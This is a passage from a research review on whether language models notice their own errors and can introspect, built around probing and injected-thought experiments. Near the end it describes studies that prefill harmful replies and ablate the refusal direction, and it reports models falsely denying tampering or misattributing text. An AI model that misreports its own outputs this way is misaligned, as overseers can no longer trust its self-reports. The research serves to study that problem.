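A model may register an error internally without mentioning it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that models often encode a correct answer even when they write a wrong one. Later studies used probes to predict whether an answer would be right. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

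Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the activations of six reasoning models to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. Most probes scored above 0.7, and one scored over 0.9 on competition maths. The activations held some information about correctness before the model had written the answer. In one model, the probe was 79% accurate at the end of a stretch of reasoning and 14% less accurate a tenth of the way through. The method worked much less well on an ordinary assistant from the same model family.

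The reasoning models didn't fully use this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped them as soon as the probe rated an answer as very likely correct, the models used 24% fewer tokens and were just as accurate.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with models' stated confidence in their own answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95, but the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. After the first step of reasoning, a probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.59. Word frequencies reveal little about whether an argument works, and a careful reader might have spotted the problem in the text, so these results do not establish the paper's conclusion that the model conceals what it knows.

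To check that the probes weren't just detecting hard problems, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In four ordinary models, the probes gave the wrong attempts higher error scores, though only slightly higher in one model. In a fifth, a reasoning model, the difference was not significant and went the other way, perhaps because only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. The probes therefore seem to detect more than difficulty in the ordinary models, but they could be detecting uncertainty, such as whether a sum is 798 or 788, rather than a mismatch between intended and produced output.

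Detecting the errors did little to help the models fix them. Having Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B retry every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the researchers triggered a retry only for answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point. If the models had worked out the right answers but written them down wrongly, a second attempt should have helped more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the correction relied on the same faulty computation as the original answer, as one would expect of mistakes in working out the answer.

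Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong values into a model's earlier answers to multi-step maths problems. In five model setups with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes separated the altered conversations from the originals with AUROCs above 0.98. But the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the inserted error would make the model's final answer wrong.

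Here the researchers know that the text departed from what the model had written or would have written, but it is less clear that the probes detected this departure. Most of the signal was already present after the network's first layer, which seems too early for the model to have worked out something like compound interest. The probes may instead have picked up on unusual numbers or units. However, Goel and colleagues found that a probe could detect types of error it hadn't been trained on, so it wasn't relying on a separate clue for each type.

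### Calculating and checking

A model can compute the right result and still fail to use it when checking a solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small models could detect errors in short solutions. A correct solution might be "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models were fairly good at detecting an error when only one of the two results was wrong, with average accuracies between 59% and 99%. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", they usually accepted the solution. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct in only 12% of these cases, although all four models could do the sums perfectly.

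The models were mainly checking whether the final answer matched the number in the equation. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of these heads attended strongly from the digits of the final answer to the same digits in the equation. The model became much more likely to reject an error that appeared in both places when they replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a prompt where the numbers disagreed.

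The models finished calculating the sum only in higher layers, after this check. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers took activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum was available, and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 points.

The models judged text supplied by the researchers, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can monitor their own output. But it does show why such monitoring would be difficult when a result forms near the top of the network, too late for a check in the middle layers to use it. Writing the result down removes this obstacle because every layer can then read it. This may be one reason chains of thought help models correct errors, since a model can calculate a sum twice and compare the two written answers.

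In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on CountDown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers. The question states the target, so this check can also be done from the text alone.

### What makes a model go back

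Adding certain directions to a model's activations can make it reconsider. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed a direction from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Adding this direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, although it didn't directly favour such words.

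The researchers also computed a similar direction by running the original base model on the same text. This direction triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model, which suggests that training gave a new use to a representation already in the base model.

It is unclear what this direction represents. It was active in much of the reasoning, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common. The model may react to disturbances, as it might when it restarts under steering, or noise may disrupt its reasoning and leave it with more errors to fix.

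Cheng and colleagues propose a more specific candidate, the model's confidence. Each time a model reached an answer, they had it complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference between activations at high and low ratings as a steering vector. Adding the vector after an answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "wait" or a similar word by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points. When the researchers kept adding the vector for the rest of the response, the models proposed about four fewer answers, with little loss of accuracy.

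The result links backtracking to confidence, but stated confidence alone poorly predicts when models backtrack. Its correlation with whether they committed to an answer was only 0.15. If low confidence triggers backtracking, the mechanism resembles conflict monitoring and has the same weakness, since a model that confidently writes 788 would get no signal to backtrack, whether or not it miscalculated.

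Models can also change their answer before writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that reasons in its activations instead of in text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, one option led for at least three steps before the model switched to another and kept it. Accuracy was 34% higher on these questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar to the wording of the question, which suggests the model was moving away from a superficial match.

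This resembles the repairs people make before speaking more than anything in a written chain of thought does, but it doesn't require the model to notice an error. The leading word in Burgess and Nozari's network also changed as processing continued, only because the right candidate gained strength.

### Which errors are slips?

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives the most direct evidence that natural errors can be mistakes, in which the text matches the model's internal state but that state is wrong. It studied small models trained on artificial maths problems. The researchers generated the problems themselves, so they knew which quantities the model needed and which it could already calculate at each step. When a model took a wrong step, its activations had usually encoded a quantity as needed or ready to calculate when it wasn't. Probes revealed some of these errors before the model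 wrote its first step.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found errors closer to slips. They had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Both reached over 90% accuracy, although half of the model's answers were wrong. So in many cases the activations contained information about the right digit while the model was about to write a different one.

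The probes do not seem to have simply done the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues found that probes could recover the numbers to be added from an early layer, but could recover their sum only from much later layers. Probes that were simply adding the numbers should have recovered the sum earlier. The researchers suggest, however, that the network holds partial and noisy information about the sum and that the probes clean it up, so the model may never have determined the correct digit.

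When the researchers used a probe to flag errors in the steps of longer problems and had the model redo those steps, the model corrected at most 11.8% of 178 errors. This low rate counts against the idea that most of the errors were slips, unless whatever caused them persisted, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48.

The studies therefore test different things:

| Study | Source of the errors | What the errors are |
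|---|---|---|
| Tsui, inserted errors | Text placed in the model's turn | Mismatches where the model would have answered correctly, but knowing the answer is enough to find them |
| Tsui, natural errors | Errors the model left uncorrected | Probably mostly mistakes |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Steps based on a wrong internal state | Mistakes |
| Zhang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues | The model's own wrong answers | Not sorted into slips and mistakes |
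| Goel and colleagues | Wrong values placed in earlier answers | Mismatches, which surface clues may reveal |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Solutions the model was asked to judge | Neither, because the text isn't the model's output |
| Sun and colleagues | Wrong digits where the right digit was partly available | Possibly slips |

Sampling could provide clearer slips, because it sometimes selects a token to which the network gave a low probability. Suppose the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.97 and a wrong one 0.03. At a temperature of 1, the software will write the wrong digit about three times in a hundred. At a temperature of 0.6, which Cheng and colleagues used, this falls to about 0.3%. They also restricted sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, which would rule out the wrong digit. Tsui's main tests used a temperature of 0.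 These settings suit the studies' purposes, but they remove most of the errors that would test for a monitor.

Researchers could instead have a model do long calculations at a temperature of 1 and record the probabilities at every digit. They could then compare how often the model corrects errors where the right digit had the highest probability and errors where a wrong digit did. A higher rate for the first kind would not be enough to show that the model detects a mismatch with its intended output, because it could find those errors by redoing the calculation. The researchers would also have to change the stored trace of the right digit without changing the text, and see whether the corrections stop.

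## Is noticing a mismatch a form of introspection?

A model can find an error in a sum by redoing it, as any reader of the transcript could. But if it rejects the word "bread" by consulting a stored trace of its earlier prediction, it uses information that a reader can't see. That sounds like introspection, the observation of one's own mental states, and Lindsey presents the "bread" experiment as evidence of it. Other researchers think ordinary text processing could produce the same behaviour. Researchers disagree both about what the experiments show and about what "introspection" should mean.

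### Competing definitions

Under the permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025), a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too easy to satisfy. They require privileged access, meaning the model must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. People have privileged access to their headaches, but not to the colour of their hair, which others can see just as well.

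Lindsey prefers this definition to Comsa and Shanahan's, but sets four criteria of his own for a model's description of its internal state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
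- Internality: the influence runs inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model may write "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then "love" because the stimulation makes that word likely. The sentence is true, but the network had not registered any thought about love before producing the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

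### Guessing the temperature

A model's guess about its own sampling temperature can count as introspection under the permissive definition, but not if introspection requires privileged access. The software applies the temperature outside the network, so the temperature can affect the network only through the words the software picks. Suppose a model writes a sentence, rereads it, finds it erratic and correctly answers that its temperature is high. Comsa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence, which shaped the answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues don't, because anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess. The guess also fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

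A model does have one possible advantage over other readers. It can compare the words with its own probabilities. Take the network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Lyon" 0.0999 and "bread" 0.0001. At a temperature of 1, the average surprisal equals the entropy, 0.33 nats. At a temperature of 2, the software draws the three words with probabilities of about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.008, and the average surprisal under the network's original probabilities rises to 0.72 nats. Over many tokens, a model that tracked the gap between surprisal and entropy could estimate its temperature even from text that looked normal to other readers. A monitor for unlikely tokens would also need to compare tokens with the model's probabilities, and G. and Lindsey found that Llama represents how surprising its latest token was.

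Models don't seem to use this advantage. Song, Lederman and colleagues had models reason about their own temperature and concluded that models can appear to introspect by the permissive definition without meeting the stricter one.

A similar dispute concerns whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, which word they would write at a given position in an answer, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On these and two related tasks, a model generally predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

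However, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) had already found a simpler explanation for such results. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they compared models' answers to questions about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities the models assigned. Models predicted other models better the more similar the two were, and they predicted themselves no better than this similarity would explain. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with a varied group of other models, not with near-copies, so their result could have the same explanation. Either way, a model that predicts its next words may just be running the computation that produces them. Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to states the network is already in.

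### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey's main experiment, the source of the "amphitheaters" reply, tests for such access directly. He asked Claude models whether they detected a "thought" he might have injected, and what it was about. In trials with an injection, he added the concept vector for one of 50 random words while the model read the question and wrote its reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept.

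Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and at the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The models that Anthropic released to the public reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, though their actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often raised false alarms.

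The yes-or-no question is there to address the last of the four criteria. An urge to say "bread" explains why a model would write "bread", but it doesn't explain why the model would first answer "yes". Lindsey tested other explanations for the "yes":

- Injection might make the model agree with anything. But Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no.
- The model might claim to detect a thought as a pretext for talking about the concept. But when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
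- Any disturbance might do. Random vectors had to be much larger to have an effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

The result depends on what the model is told to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in just 2 of 50 replies.

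### A bias towards "yes"

In smaller models, the detection can be an illusion. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the yes-or-no test on Llama-3.1-8B and adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no". With a strong injection in the first layer, the model was right 97.3% of the time. But the same injection also pushed it toward "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the others. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so a general shift toward "yes" explains the apparent detection without introspection.

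Hahami and colleagues then used questions on which a bias towards "yes" can't help. They injected a vector at one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected a vector at each of two sentences, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded only when the injection came in the early layers. An injection that early is much like changing the words, so the model may have treated the sentence as containing something strange.

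### Detecting anything odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) turns that possibility into a general objection. Models learn to detect unusual text. An injected vector makes the activations unusual, and a question about injected thoughts prompts the model to answer "yes" whenever something is unusual. The model can do this without representing the activations as its own or distinguishing them from the text it is reading.

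To test this, they added trials that changed only the prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". At first, the models could report only an injected thought or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much like Claude, detecting some injected thoughts with very few false alarms, but they also classified altered prompts as injected thoughts. The researchers then added a third answer for an altered prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything in either version.

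This is good evidence that the models don't know where a disturbance comes from, but weaker evidence that they have no access to their activations. The line about sushi was in the prompt, so a model that failed to report a manipulated prompt had also failed at a simple reading task. *Latent Introspection* adds that an altered prompt changes the activations too, so a model might detect the change in both cases and be confused only about its source.

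The type of injection may also matter. In Llama-3.1-70B, injection worked best at layer 2 of 80, where the activations are still close to the input. The researchers also searched later layers, but they used vectors of a fixed length. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the same vector may disturb later layers much less. They couldn't test Claude, because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

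Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who labelled sentences according to a model's own activations and showed that the model could learn to predict the labels from examples. A simple classifier could predict many of these labels from the input words alone. When Singh and colleagues used a direction in the activations unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

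### First-order and second-order processing

They also argue, as a matter of principle, that passing every such test wouldn't establish introspection, because everything a language model does uses its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, and nobody would call that introspection. In their view, introspection is a second-order process that takes a representation of another of the system's own processes as its input and is distinct from that process. The two processes can be separated in people, since two people may answer equally many questions correctly while one is much better at judging which of their own answers are right.

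Singh and colleagues therefore treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They define it using mutual information, I(x; y), which measures how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. If t is the text, h(t) the activations and y what the model must report about them, I(t; y) must be low and I(h(t); y) high.

If this condition is taken literally, no natural state of a model could meet it. A copy of the model can recover the activations from the transcript, so t determines h(t) and therefore y, and the two quantities are equal. The condition works only if I(t; y) represents what an outsider with limited resources could infer about y from t, which is why Song, Lederman and colleagues refer to the amount of computation required. Injected vectors avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses them independently of the text.

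### An alarm without a message

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models may detect that a concept has been injected without identifying which one. The study injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. The highest rates for Llama-3.1-405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought in trials without injection, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

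When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If a model had partial access to the content, injecting "volcanoes" should produce guesses such as "mountain" or "fire" more often than "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald also tested stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, so that it was off while Qwen replied. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply on average, and right ones between 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer. Both results suggest that Qwen detects that something is wrong, but names the right concept only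 if continued steering pushes it towards that word.

Some of the detection is also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it was better at detecting its own injections, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models seem able to introspect. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

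Like Nozari's smoke detector, this kind of alarm would let a model detect that a word was wrong but not recover the word that should have been there.

### What produces the report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism Gemma-3-27B uses to detect injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and traced how the model's answer changed from "no" to "yes".

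By default, a group of "gate" features in the later layers promotes the answer "no". An injection activates other features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, soon after layer 37. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the injected word is "granite", while others respond to interjections and abrupt changes in a text. Together they suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". When the researchers held the 200 strongest gates at their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's accuracy when forced to name the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming must rely largely on other parts of the network.

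For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injected thought whether Macar and colleagues added or subtracted the difference between the two concept vectors. This is hard to explain as a simple push towards "yes", because if adding the difference pushed the model towards "yes", subtracting it should push the model towards "no".

The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published a copy of the model from each stage of training, and it first distinguished trials with an injected thought from trials without one after direct preference optimisation. G. and Lindsey found that OLMo-3 also became more confident in its own text at this stage, regardless of the format. The two changes may be related, but direct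 preference optimisation alters so much that they could easily be separate.

Models can also detect more than they usually report. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. If half of the trials have an injection, the share of correct answers rises from about 55% to 78%. Adding a single trained vector to the network's activations at one layer raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't in the vector's training data, with no false alarms.

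Singh and colleagues accept that this is the right kind of evidence, but don't think it settles the question. The vector mostly makes the model more likely to report what it detects. They would also expect to find a circuit that responds to anomalies if the model only detects anomalies. Macar and colleagues themselves find it somewhat unclear how to define the difference between simulated and genuine introspection.

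### Signals the model denies

*Latent Introspection* describes a model whose intermediate layers contain evidence of an injection even though its answers deny one. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and afterwards asked whether there had been an injection. The probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A logit lens, as in the seahorse analysis, showed that "yes" became more likely after an injection from about layer 48 of 64, and that its probability approached 100% around layers 58 to 62. The last two or three layers then suppressed it.

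Information in the prompt could weaken this suppression. When the prompt included a passage on how transformers can access their earlier states and a summary of Lindsey's results, the model answered "yes" with a probability of 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Its late layers also carried information about which concept was injected, up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits when the model had to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. With the prompt that gave the highest figure, these layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

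Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering can persist in a network without the network recognising them. *Latent Introspection* accepts this and limits its claim to what it calls a first-order account, in which the injected representation remains in the KV cache and later processing reads it to answer the question.

The effect of prompting also varies in ways that are hard to explain. When the question was only whether some concept seemed prominent, meaningless filler text helped most. In Llama-3.3-70B, the passage that had helped Qwen reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because the model then answered "yes" on 97% of the trials without an injection. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to factual questions that often confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. A single yes-or-no rate is therefore poor evidence of whether a model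 has the ability.

### From injected thoughts to intended words

Nearly all of this evidence concerns injected thoughts, and detecting a mismatch is a different task. An injected thought is a disturbance in the activations, while the odd item in the "bread" experiment is a word in the text. Lindsey found that the two tasks depend on different layers. Macar and colleagues warn that their circuit may not apply outside the injection experiment.

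The objection that models only detect that something is odd is weaker against the "bread" experiment. Lindsey added a disturbance to the activations, and the model became less likely to report that anything was wrong. A general anomaly detector should have made such reports more likely. The vector also had to match the forced word, so the mechanism must be sensitive to content, unlike the one Lederman and Mahowald describe. The more serious alternative, discussed earlier with prefills, is that the vector made "bread" seem relevant to the sentence.

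Whether comparing the output with a stored prediction would count as introspection depends on the definition. The table applies the definitions to the three ways a model could reject "bread": reading the text as anyone would, recomputing what it would have written, and retrieving its stored prediction.

| How the model rejects "bread" | Comsa and Shanahan | Song, Lederman and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
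|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | No, because the earlier prediction plays no part | No, because others can do it equally well | No | No |
| Recomputing | No, for the same reason | Yes, if no outsider could do it as well at the same cost | No, because it doesn't depend on the earlier state | No |
| Remembering | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Meets the first three criteria, with the fourth open | Only if a distinct second-order process is involved |

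The permissive definition is harder to meet here than it was for temperature. A high temperature causes erratic text, so a model that reads the text responds indirectly to the temperature. But a researcher chose "bread", and the model's earlier prediction had no influence on that choice. A model that only reads the text can therefore be right about what it intended even if the intention had no effect on its answer.

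For remembering, it is hard to say whether the comparison itself is second-order. In the mechanism Lindsey proposes, an attention head compares the word that appeared with the word the network had predicted. The head takes the result of one of the network's own computations as input, but so does every layer after the first. The operation also looks ordinary, since the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found compare two numbers in a text in much the same way, and nobody would call that introspection. The comparison would be second-order if the model represented that the word differs from what it was going to write, rather than only that the word is unlikely in this context.

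A word that fits the context is usually also the word the model intended, but not always. Suppose researchers train a model to answer "bread" to a question where readers would expect "Paris". If they then insert "Paris" as the model's answer, the word fits the context but isn't what the model was about to write. A second-order monitor should flag "Paris" but not "bread". However, a check that relied on the model's retrained expectations might do the same, unless the researchers also altered the stored prediction.

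### Does a monitor need introspection?

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether noticing a mismatch counts as introspection, because the user gets a better answer either way. Levelt's perceptual loop catches errors with the system people use to understand others, and McKenzie and colleagues' model restarted off-topic answers after only reading them.

Outside software can also detect some mismatches. The program that picks each token has the network's probabilities, so it can record that "bread" had a surprisal of 9.2 nats when the entropy was 0.33. If it has a record that someone else supplied a word, it doesn't need a report from the model. But the probabilities cover only the next token, so the program can't determine whether "It" starts "It's Paris" or departs from the answer, unless researchers also give it a probe that reads the model's plan.

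A model would most need access to its stored intentions when the text looks right but isn't what it was going to write, such as a passage that imitates its style well but argues for the option it would have rejected. Current models do badly in this situation. Wang and colleagues found that detection fell sharply when the text matched the model's style, and Napa and colleagues found that models had no advantage in checking their own reasoning. If these models can introspect on their intentions, they seldom do so when reading the text isn't enough to reveal a mismatch.

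### What would change each side's mind

Singh and colleagues say they would first need to see a model distinguish altered activations from altered prompts. Researchers would then have to find a part of the network that, when disabled, stops the model judging its own states but leaves the processes it judges intact. For output monitoring, disabling that part would leave the model able to predict the same words and find odd words in other people's text, but unable to tell which words in its own turn it had meant to write. Lederman and Mahowald's view would be harder to maintain if wrong guesses about injected concepts were usually close in meaning to the right ones.

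Evidence could also count against introspection. If another model of similar ability identified the unintended words from the transcript alone as accurately as the model that had been writing, there would be no sign of privileged access. If researchers erased the stored prediction and the model's verdicts stayed the same, there would be no sign of privileged access to that prediction in particular.

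With existing tools, researchers could give Gemma-3-27B the altered prompts from Singh and colleagues' study and record the activity of the gates and evidence carriers that Macar and colleagues identified. If the line about sushi suppressed the gates through the same carriers as an injected vector, the circuit would be a general detector of odd input. If the line did not suppress the gates, the network would treat disturbances in its own activations differently from disturbances in the text, even though the model's answers do not distinguish between the two.

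## Would monitoring its output make a model's reports about itself more honest?

A model can correct an error without checking its earlier state, but a truthful answer to "Did you mean to write that?" depends on what that state was. If the model guesses from the transcript, its answer may sound reasonable but be wrong.

A model is introspectively honest if it reports what its internal state supports and admits when it can't tell. It can be honest in this sense and still be wrong about the world. For example, if a model wrongly believes that Lyon is the capital of France and writes "Lyon", it is honest when it says it meant to write "Lyon". The standard is stricter than sincerity, because a confabulated reason fails it even if nothing in the model represents the reason as false.

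With a working monitor, a model could report that it didn't intend words someone else had put in its turn. It could also flag slips, so a user who saw a wrong digit would know that the calculation behind it may still be sound. If the model claimed that it meant a word, the claim would be based on what it had been about to write. At present, such a claim may be only a plausible story, like the reasons Claude gave for "bread".

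### Harmful replies that someone else began

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of such reports. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 1,085 requests from collections of harmful prompts. Each model answered every request both freely and after the researchers had written an opening for its reply that complied with the request. They then asked Lindsey's question about whether the reply was an accident. In separate runs, they asked whether anyone had tampered with the response.

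The main analysis covers only requests where the inserted opening changed whether the reply was safe, which left 119 to 492 requests per model. On average, the models claimed to have meant 25.3% of these altered replies.

A model that claimed none of its replies would score a perfect zero on that figure, so the researchers also define a recognition gap, which is the share of its free replies that a model claims minus the share of altered replies that it claims. Qwen3-14B claimed 86.8% of its free replies and 12.7% of the altered ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points and the largest of the ten models.

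| Model | Free replies claimed | Altered replies claimed | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |

Qwen3-4B claimed very few altered replies, but it also claimed few of its own. On average, the ten models claimed only about 48% of their free replies, so wrongly disowning their own text was a bigger problem than wrongly claiming someone else's.

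Even Qwen3-14B's answers would be an unreliable way to detect altered replies. If someone else wrote the beginning of 100 out of 10,000 replies, the model would disown about 87 of those 100, but also about 1,307 of the 9,900 it had written freely. Only about 6% of the replies it disowned would be altered. The free replies in this test were mostly refusals, so the model could disown everyday answers at quite a different rate.

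The scoring adds some uncertainty because software sorted every answer into a claim or a rejection, and many answers were neither. When the researchers categorised the Qwen models' claims, 62.5% restated ethical principles and only 10.6% plainly affirmed that the reply was intentional. One answer counted as a claim was only a statement that the model does not create explicit content. The software agreed fairly well with human annotators, but the 25.3% figure depends partly on how one interprets such evasive answers.

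There is also no category for "can't tell" answers. Only 0.4% of rejections and 1.3% of claims fell outside the categories, so such answers seem to have been very rare, if there were any.

### Accident or tampering

When asked about tampering instead, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B almost always denied it, whether or not it had happened. So Qwen3-14B usually said it had not meant the altered reply and, when asked separately, that nobody had interfered with it. Together, these answers falsely imply that the model made the mistake on its own. The Qwen models kept denying tampering at least 99.9% of the time even when the researchers told them to be gullible and insecure and to doubt their own judgement.

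In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the answers did depend on whether there had been tampering, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

Other results suggest that the Qwen models were mostly responding to the harmfulness of the text. This weakens a possible defense of the models, that a mismatch signal shows only that a word was unintended and not who put it there. Singh and colleagues' models had similar difficulty telling an injected thought from an altered prompt.

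### Disowning text because it is harmful

When the models disowned a reply, they often gave safety as the reason. About half of the rejections from the Llama models cited a policy, and about half of those from the Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols. Rejections from the Qwen models most often stated only that the reply was unintended.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the mechanism for refusing requests produces these answers. In each model's activations, they found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then edited the weights so the network could no longer write to that direction. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six models they analysed. Before the edit, Qwen3-14B claimed 42% of altered replies and 84% of free ones over the full set of requests. Afterwards, it claimed 74% of both.

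Removing a random direction had a similar effect in some models, though it should not have. In Qwen3-14B, it closed the gap as completely as removing the refusal direction did. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap was 13 points before any edit, about 18 after removing random directions, and 2 after removing the refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore matters, but some models' judgements about their own text are also easy to disrupt.

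The harmless insertions described earlier support the same conclusion for the Qwen models. Qwen3-14B identified irrelevant but harmless insertions as its own output as often as it did text it had actually generated. It apparently disowned harmful replies because they were harmful, much as a person shown an offensive letter might say "I would never write that" without remembering whether they wrote it. Inferring authorship from content in this way is reasonable and often correct, but it isn't a report of what the model had been about to write.

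This explanation fits the Gemma models less well. Gemma-3-27B was more likely to disown the harmless insertions than the harmful ones, so it must have detected something besides harm. The researchers also had trouble isolating a clean refusal direction in the Gemma models, and removing it may have disrupted other processing.

### Training on the question

The researchers then trained nine of the models to claim their free replies and disown the altered ones. They tried three methods: imitating correct answers, learning from rewards, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the trained models on a set of harmful requests kept out of training.

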